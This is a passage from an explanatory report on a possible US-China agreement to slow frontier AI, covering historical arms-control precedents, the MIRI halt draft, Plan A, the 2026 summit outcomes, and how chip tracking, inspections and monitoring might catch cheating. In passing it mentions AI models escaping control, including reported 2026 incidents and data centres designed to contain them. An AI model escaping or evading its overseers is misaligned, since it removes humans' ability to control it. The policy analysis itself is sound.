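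The memorandum has not yet led to inspections of the bombed sites. Within days, a senior Iranian diplomat said access would have to wait for a final agreement and an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). In November, the IAEA told its board that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. On 7 December, Iran's nuclear chief said the country had the expertise to rebuild its damaged sites, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

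If there is a final deal with Iran, inspectors will have to reconstruct what happened while they were away. Former officials told Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* that success would depend on how much access inspectors get. An AI agreement signed after a campaign of sabotage could have the same problem, and chips and model weights are much easier to move than a uranium enrichment plant.

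### The cases compared

| Case | Who led | What the parties exchanged | Threat | How they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | US in shipbuilding | All stopped building; Japan accepted a smaller fleet and got a ban on new Pacific forts | A building race | No inspections, but ships were hard to hide | Limits lasted until the end of 1936 |
| MIRVs, 1969–72 | US | Nothing | Continued US deployment | Satellites and radar could have detected tests | Soviet MIRVs from 1974 |
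| Missile defence, 1972 | Neither clearly | Both gave up nationwide defences | US deployment | Mainly satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Unclear | US stopped first; the Soviet Union later promised to | None | No inspections | Secret Soviet programme |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel | Nothing | Air attack | Inspectors saw only declared sites | Secret Iraqi weapons programme |
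| Iran deal, 2015 | US and its partners | Nuclear limits for sanctions relief | Sanctions, sabotage and possible strikes | Close international inspection | US withdrew in 2018 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | US and Israel | Promise to dilute uranium for waived sanctions | Repeated bombing | No access to bombed sites | Unresolved in December 2026 |

None of these states threatened sabotage while offering to stop the same work itself, so the cases do not directly test the trade that Delaney has in mind. The closest case is the Washington treaty. The United States threatened a naval arms race but offered to limit its own fleet, and Japan accepted. But the United States was the stronger party, and Israel and the United States were also stronger than the countries they attacked. China would be trying to coerce the country that leads in AI, though unlike Iraq and Iran, it has nuclear weapons to discourage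 retaliation.

In the bargains that lasted longest, the leader gave up things it might not have built anyway. Congress did not want to pay for the largest navy in 1922 or for a full missile defence in 1972. Nixon kept MIRVs, which were cheap and already working. Frontier AI is more like MIRVs, because American companies are already building it and expect to make a lot of money from it.

### How far the comparison goes

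Seven cases are too few to show how often such bargains succeed, and they are not a random sample. People remember treaties and air strikes better than negotiations that never started. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman point out that most rivals never agree to limit their arms. The cases also overlap, since the same president made three of the decisions within three years.

Governments were the only customers for battleships and nuclear missiles, so they could stop a race by cancelling orders. But private companies build frontier AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. Uranium enrichment is a better comparison, because enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal addressed this by limiting how much uranium Iran could enrich and to what level. An AI agreement would need a similar line between ordinary use and dangerous development,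 but AI researchers don't yet agree on what to measure.

A nuclear missile is also dangerous mainly to the country it is aimed at. Governments that feared losing control of their own superintelligence would have a stronger reason to stop than any state in these cases had.

The Soviet germ programme is a reason for doubt. Its weapons could infect the people who made them, and an accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. The government covered up the accident and kept the programme going for more than ten years afterwards.

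## What deals have been proposed, and what have the two governments agreed?

Two groups of researchers have described in detail what a US-China deal on AI could contain. Both proposals would have the two governments track AI chips and inspect each other's data centres, but the groups disagree about whether AI should keep improving while the deal lasts. Other proposals would require much less. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and have agreed to even less than that.

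### A halt with no end date

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop AI development before any system could automate AI research. It would mainly limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

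These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 used about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. A model whose weights OpenAI published later that year used about five times the allowed amount.

Chinese companies have already passed this ceiling, so it would work more like a freeze. Both countries could keep using their existing models, and the American models would still be better. China could catch up only by finding ways to get more out of small training runs, but the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

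The agreement would last until somebody could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement and could change the thresholds. The council would stay small so it could act quickly.

Under the draft, other countries would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt projects heading for superintelligence. This resembles the threat in MAIM, except that the United States and China would make it together.

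Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

### Plan A

Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI keep improving at a pace that both governments control. Scott Alexander explains the reasoning behind it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote some of the scenario's text but gives only his own opinions in the post.

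In the scenario, alarming AI incidents in the late 2020s convince the US government that events are getting out of control. Analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees.

This is almost the reverse of the trade Delaney has in mind. The United States makes the offer because it fears losing control of AI, and China doesn't have to threaten sabotage.

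In the scenario, China has two reasons to accept. Like their American counterparts, its leaders worry that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they can't rule out a threat to human existence. They also believe they are losing the race, so they would prefer an enforced tie. The second reason fits the evidence on Chinese policy much better than the first.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. They would then move almost all of the chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two.

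Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling. From the early 2030s both countries would raise this ceiling at the same rate, and people everywhere could use the resulting AI. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Those systems would work on AI safety inside data centres designed to prevent their escape. If all went well, the two countries could move on to superintelligence around 2040.

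Under the shared ceiling, the United States would give up its whole lead. In return, both countries would become much richer. Alexander expects the economy to grow by more than 100 percent in some years, and argues that powerful AI would produce enough to satisfy everyone.

In the earlier example of a pause with no winner, the pause was worth half as much as a safe victory, and each government kept to it only if C, the harm from losing control, exceeded 2.33. If the shared benefits of Plan A raised the value of the deal from 0.5 to 0.75, that threshold would fall to 0.67. The leader, which had a 73 percent chance of winning a race, would then prefer the deal to a mutual race even if it had no fear of losing control. If the deal were worth 0.85, neither country would gain by cheating, however little it feared AI.

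But a government that cares mainly about its rank would not value a shared gain so highly. Growth could also bring the rivalry back. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold within a decade. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. The two governments would have to agree on how fast their economies grow, as well as how fast AI research proceeds.

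### Why Plan A has a deadline

Alexander thinks the greatest danger in going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. He mentions New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which failed much sooner. Either country could also be hiding some chips, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary research hardware. He concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

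Scher and colleagues accept a much longer halt because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a deadline is dangerous because it may arrive before the problem is solved. But a halt meant to last decades may end having achieved little if Alexander is right about how long treaties last. The disagreement depends partly on whether researchers can learn to control superintelligence by studying weaker systems. Plan A would give them much more capable systems to study.

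Plan A also provides for destroying new compute if the deal fails. This provision matters more for Plan A than for the institute's draft because Plan A allows much more construction. Without it, if the deal collapsed, both countries could be racing with far more computing power than when they signed.

The AI Futures Project offers a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims to gain more than 25 years. In an online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

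### Objections to Plan A

Critics object that Plan A has no procedure for joint decisions. The two governments would have to agree on how fast to raise the ceiling, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and when it was safe enough to go further. American and Chinese experts could easily disagree about all of these. If raising the ceiling required both governments' agreement, the more cautious one could block progress indefinitely, and the other could only accept this or leave the deal.

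The council in the institute's draft would not fully solve this problem either, because neither of its first two members could outvote the other. But deadlock would do less damage under that draft, since the halt would continue.

Another objection is that the plan assumes the political change it needs. Alexander acknowledges that in the scenario the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart US efforts when that serves its interests. This is a reasonable way to describe a goal, and the AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation. But Plan A doesn't explain how a president who has called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, or his successor, would come to propose the deal. Friedman thinks the AI Futures Project has mistaken a clear technical design for a politically feasible one.

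In the scenario, Americans change their minds after alarming incidents that resemble those of 2026 involving Claude Mythos and OpenAI's escaped models. The administration has delayed some releases since April but has not offered China a joint limit. Plan A may therefore need a much worse incident than any so far.

One reader in the online discussion raised a problem for any deal based on chips. If researchers could still publish freely, the reader argued, somebody would probably discover an algorithm that made AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

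One of the scenario's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. The deal would then survive only if both feared misaligned AI enough to hold back without being able to check on each other. Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, but it relies more on openness than on the research bans in the institute's draft.

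### Limiting electricity

The investor Albert Wenger has proposed a simpler limit, on the gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. Governments already measure electricity, and a large data centre uses as much as a city. Under this limit, governments would not need to inspect every training run or agree on how to measure intelligence.

The wording of the limit would decide which country benefited. Suppose the United States has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres and China has two, so the United States has ten times as much capacity. If each could add two gigawatts a year, the United States would have only 2.5 times as much after five years. If each could add 10 percent a year, it would still have ten times as much. China would therefore have good reason to reject the percentage limit, while the United States would have good reason to reject a limit that let both countries add the same amount.

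Even the equal rule would help China less than these figures suggest, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's. China might ask for more gigawatts or better chips to make up for this.

An electricity limit would slow the growth of compute, but AI could keep improving because companies could install more efficient chips, find better algorithms, or move capacity from serving customers to research. One commenter on Plan A still prefers tight limits on compute supply to the large-scale building that the plan allows, and thinks such limits might gain 15 to 30 years even without a ban on better algorithms.

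### Safety work without a slowdown

Researchers at Carnegie and Brookings have suggested a narrower approach, with the two governments taking parallel safety measures or holding talks about extreme risks. For example, each government could require its own companies to test models for the same dangers, without making its rules depend on the other's.

This is the easiest course to begin because neither country would have to give up its position in the race. Cheating also could not easily wreck it. If China tested its models less thoroughly than it claimed, the United States would be disappointed but would not have lost its lead by relying on the promise.

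Parallel measures could still reduce the danger considerably. In one version of Gan's model, a one-year American pause lowered the risk more than a two-year mutual pause did, if China adopted half of America's progress in safety. For parallel measures to have this effect, they would have to lead China to adopt that much, including methods for making AI safe as well as for testing it.

| Proposal | What the US gives up | What China gives up | What both get | When it ends |
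|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up | Time to solve the safety problem | When superintelligence is safe to build |
| Plan A | Its lead and sole control of its chips | Sole control of its chips and any hope of winning | Shared access to steadily better AI | Around 2040, if safety research succeeds |
| Gigawatt limit | Faster growth in compute, its main advantage | Some of its own expansion | Slower progress | No natural end |
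| Parallel safety measures | Very little | Very little | Fewer accidents | Whenever either government loses interest |

### Beijing and Washington

Some news aggregators have reported that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the official American account does not support this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese promises to buy farm products, and new boards to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The White House is very unlikely to have left a signed AI pact out of a list detailed enough to include restored market access for American beef.

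China's commerce ministry also dates the first AI talks to September. They took place during trade negotiations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, used those meetings to work on a channel for AI emergencies.

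Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical but name the technology differently. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

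The American name for the dialogue refers to "super intelligence", but the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds humans. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but neither China's text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses it.

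The texts also differ slightly on timing. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". Neither version includes a limit on AI development.

The incident channel has been compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It was unclear in September which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

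A working channel could make a crisis less dangerous. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Beijing mistook it for sabotage. The message would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered sabotage could send the same one. The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

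*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent set out the administration's aims for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. The plan is close to the narrower option of parallel safety measures.

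Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China. Three days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Their meeting lasted about an hour (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. It also reports that Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

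Bessent reported the most specific result after he returned home. He said the two leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

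If Xi did agree, each country has accepted a limit in return for the other accepting the same one. But the limit covers only how armed forces use AI, so companies remain free to build stronger systems. Both governments are probably giving up little, because few leaders want a machine to start a war without their approval. President Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024.

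BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish basic safety guardrails. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks confirm it.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate round of talks or any agreed testing methods.

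### How far this is from a trade

The AI terms published after the three summits commit the two governments to talk and to warn each other, and perhaps to keep people in charge of major military decisions. They contain no promise to stop developing anything in return for the other side's restraint, and each government could meet all of these commitments while developing AI as fast as it can.

Neither government has publicly offered to slow frontier development if the other does. The American position is close to the opposite. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and called this the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. His concern is about what people will do with Chinese AI, and Washington has so far responded by restricting China's chips.

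China has been more willing to talk about controlling AI, but no more specific about what it would give up. In an answer on 8 December, its foreign ministry neither accepted nor refused a coordinated slowdown, and that is the closest either government has come to discussing such a trade in public. One of them may have gone further in private, where an offer would be less embarrassing to make and easier to withdraw.

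Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main issues left over from Shenzhen are tariffs and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

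## Could either side catch cheating in time?

A government that suspects cheating needs evidence early enough to restart its own AI development before its rival gains an advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking what a country declares and looking for what it hides. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared training runs and models match the country's description. They also have to show that nobody used the known data centres for anything else, and that the country has no secret ones.

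Most verification proposals start with compute. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier AI requires it, and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Research is therefore the hardest thing to check.

Plan A would make companies publish what happens in their research data centres as it happens. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that a monthly auditor would leave a company a month to cheat between visits. The auditor might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Competitors reading the published logs would have the expertise to notice cheating and a motive to complain about it.

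### Finding the chips and watching them

Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across several sites, so a cheater doesn't need one conspicuous building. Inspectors would begin with each country's own declaration, then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. They could start at once if both governments let them in.

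Chips could also report their location. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip, and the time it took to reply would show roughly how far away it was. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a cheater who extracted the key could make a device elsewhere reply in the chip's place.

Inspectors then have to learn what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could rerun parts of some jobs to check it. If they could account for nearly all the chips' computing time, too little would be left for a forbidden training run. They would have to do the reruns on computers that both countries trusted, and nobody has built these yet.

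A cruder method is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could serve customers but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

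*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that would reveal more about each job while protecting companies' secrets. Devices on the network cables would record the traffic between chips and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would pick some records at random, and the data centre would have to feed the originals into a sealed computer system. It would check them against the hashes and disclose only what both countries had agreed to, such as whether a job broke the rules.

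The inspectors would need to check only a sample of jobs, because a cheater has to escape every check to stay hidden. If one job in a hundred broke the rules, a reliable check of 300 random jobs would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation.

The equipment might be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices on a data centre's connections to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's own cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside would be harder. Kokotajlo's team expects verification to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

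| Method | What it could catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Missing or undeclared chips at known sites | Usable now, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any cheating that an insider reveals | Usable now, but depends on how loyal the insiders are |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and programmes | Usable now, but hard for others to verify |
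| Devices added to existing data centres | Forbidden jobs at known sites | Needs development |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden jobs, in the most detail | Needs development, and perhaps new chips |

Plan A allows one to two years for developing its monitoring technology, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in major military operations, would probably be harder to verify than a limit on training.

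Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the monitoring hardware until researchers make substantial progress. If the two governments signed an agreement in 2027, they would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies. Scher and Thiergart think more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That means a slowdown soon would require China to let many more foreigners into its data centres than one starting a few years later might.

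### The chips that inspectors miss

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and the rest could be traced through the customer records of Nvidia and the chip factories. Public information would not be enough, because the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which was compiled from public sources, covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

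Company records work well for tracking legal chip sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses sellers' public filings to estimate that China has legally bought computing power equal to about 460,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range: 395,000 to 570,000).

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had obtained roughly another 1.2 million by other means. If so, inspectors who found all of those would still have to find about 96 percent of the smuggled chips to account for 98.5 percent of China's total.

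Inspectors may be able to find smuggled chips, since the chips are most useful in large data centres that would be inspected anyway. But owners have a reason to hide them as long as possession is evidence of a crime. An amnesty would help, although the US would have to forgive some of the smuggling it has spent years trying to stop.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. To test this, the team imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric station and worked out how many smuggled chips it could run. In that version of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million.

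Kokotajlo adds that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant American projects could do it in months. People who worry most about hidden chips should therefore worry even more about having no deal. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce. If a small project is enough to reach superintelligence, finding 98.5 percent of the chips would not prevent a breakout.

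Training a frontier model on ordinary computers is a much smaller danger for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that it would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations was only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

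### How long is the response window?

Gan uses a game to show when monitoring can sustain an agreement. Its response window is the time a follower advancing in secret needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. With his starting numbers, the follower needs twelve months and the leader can restart immediately, so the window is twelve months.

Each country values the four possible outcomes as follows:

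| Outcome | Value to each country |
|---|---|
| Advancing in secret while the rival keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring can change the result in five steps:

1. One country secretly resumes development. If the other finds out within the response window, it can restart too, and both countries end up in a race worth 1.0.
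2. The threat to restart is believable, because racing is worth more than waiting while the rival pulls ahead.
3. A cheater therefore gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent.
4. Better monitoring costs more. A shorter window requires faster detection, so the cost rises as the window shrinks.
5. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

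The time available to catch cheating shrinks even if both countries comply, because both keep installing chips during the pause. If the trailing country cheats later, it will have more compute to do it with.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | What the pause is worth after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
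| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the window falls below 6.89 months. Monitoring then costs more than 1.5, and both countries would rather race. The visible gap between their AI is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | How long the agreement can last |
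|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 months |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 months |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

If the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the pause becomes more valuable, so each country has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would have to confirm that the follower was doing that much. In the example with cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end.

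All of these numbers are illustrative. Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring himself, and says that no evidence guides some of the values. The game is useful for showing which changes make an agreement last longer, but not for predicting how many months a real treaty would survive.

It also sets a low standard for success. The monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of not being caught in time. If governments wanted to cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the monitoring would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what each gains from the agreement. A government that believes one successful breakout could be permanent may well want that much protection. Monitoring would have to cost about 70 percent less than Gan assumes before the gain from the agreement would cover it.

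On the other hand, being overtaken might not be a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader during the pause. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The game therefore describes a world where even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

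Fear of AI makes both countries want the pause, but too much fear also makes it hard to enforce the pause by threatening to race. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from his racing simulation, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race. The follower knows this, so it has no reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

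The game also assumes that every alarm is correct. Cankaya warns that a hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused too many, a cheater could pass off violations as faults. The two countries would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

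Tracking chips could considerably lengthen the time available to catch cheating. In Gan's model, the cheater uses its whole national programme, but if its known data centres were monitored, it could use only its hidden chips. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5 percent of the chips would support about 12 percent of the normal speed. By the simple formula used earlier, a follower that gets 80 percent of its progress by copying would then take about 26 months to catch up with a halted leader, instead of 12. This assumes that the follower copies as fast as before and that its research speed stays constant. Tracking would not protect against a country that expelled the inspectors and used all its chips, but that breach would be obvious without monitoring equipment.

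### When the rivals are close

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible. At half that cost, an agreement can begin, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheater takes the lead on the first day. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country needs the equivalent of twelve months' full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement can last 12.4 months, but if six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't begin.

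Restraint is worth most to American leaders when it comes from a rival with plenty of compute, but that rival is also the hardest to hold to its promise. China's shortage of compute makes an agreement easier to enforce in 2026 than it would be if Huawei caught up with Nvidia.

Too large an American lead also shortens the agreement. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control over AI after a race instead of half, it has more reason to keep the agreement, since that share also applies if the two countries cooperate. But the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, so the agreement lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9. The United States could make cheating less tempting by promising China a larger share of the benefits.

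### What inspection gives away

In Gan's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that would assure a rival of a country's compliance can also threaten that country's security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to attack. Two countries could therefore both want to stop but be unable to agree on inspections.

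The cameras and network devices may cost less than 1 percent as much as the data centres they monitor, but a government could still refuse them because of what they would reveal. Gan's game leaves out this concern because his monitoring cost covers only resources.

The problem is particularly serious when one side has threatened sabotage, because a list of declared data centres is also a list of targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, but a declaration would add the smaller ones. Inspectors would also learn which sites trained frontier models, how their networks were connected and where they got their power and cooling. A saboteur who wanted to delay American AI research without shutting down consumer services would need this information.

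China would be taking a risk too. If it offered to open its sites while threatening American ones, Washington would gain better targets for retaliation.

The United States has more technical secrets to lose. Publishing research, as Plan A recommends, would help China see whether American companies were cheating, but it would presumably also help Chinese companies catch up.

Cankaya's system reduces this exposure by keeping the original data inside the monitored site. Exposure also depends on who does the inspecting. According to Uppsala University (2026), bilateral treaties use the two parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. An international agency could instead keep the detailed records and tell each government only whether the other had complied, but both governments would then have to trust the agency.

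Kokotajlo would instead make new data centres easy for the rival to destroy. Chips in the United States might stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and vice versa. Or each country could build its new data centres near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, troops could seize them, at much less risk of a world war than from missile strikes on Virginia.

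Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, objected that neither country might dare to destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own in return and by then much of both economies would depend on them. A cheater might bet that its rival would not accept such a loss. Kokotajlo wants the attacker to lose a lot, so that no government attacks over a trade dispute. But he concedes that a country could get away with building superintelligence if the others thought it would probably turn out well.

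### How an agreement would end

An agreement also needs a way to end without starting a new race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined past treaties on arms and the environment and found none with conditions for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to develop AI rapidly once the limits end. The governments could instead keep the limits until AI stopped causing serious incidents, but someone who wanted to prolong them could stage an incident. A quiet period under strict limits would also be weak evidence of whether AI would be safe without them. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, although governments might refuse to let it decide for them.

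Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments couldn't agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. He has in mind a limit on training compute that rises in steps, so the race would not restart all at once.

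Five years is much longer than the agreements in Gan's examples. Even if monitoring cost half as much, his model implies that a pause that long would run into trouble after about three years. The countries could tighten the monitoring as the window shrank, or agree to a series of shorter pauses. They could also keep the window from shrinking by freezing new AI chips, since in the model it shrinks only because compute grows.

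A freeze would also make a collapse less dangerous. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence when it signs in 2029. Without a freeze, it might have enough extra chips by 2033 to be only a month away. He still prefers to let compute grow, because safer methods may need more of it and because a government can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. But he considers a ban on new data centres a reasonable alternative.

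Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is short for an arms control treaty; the Washington treaty on battleships required two years. He chose four months because it is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, and a signatory might have to respond to an outsider that was building one. The clause might also persuade a nervous government to announce its departure, and so warn its rival, instead of cheating in secret.

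### Countries that have not signed

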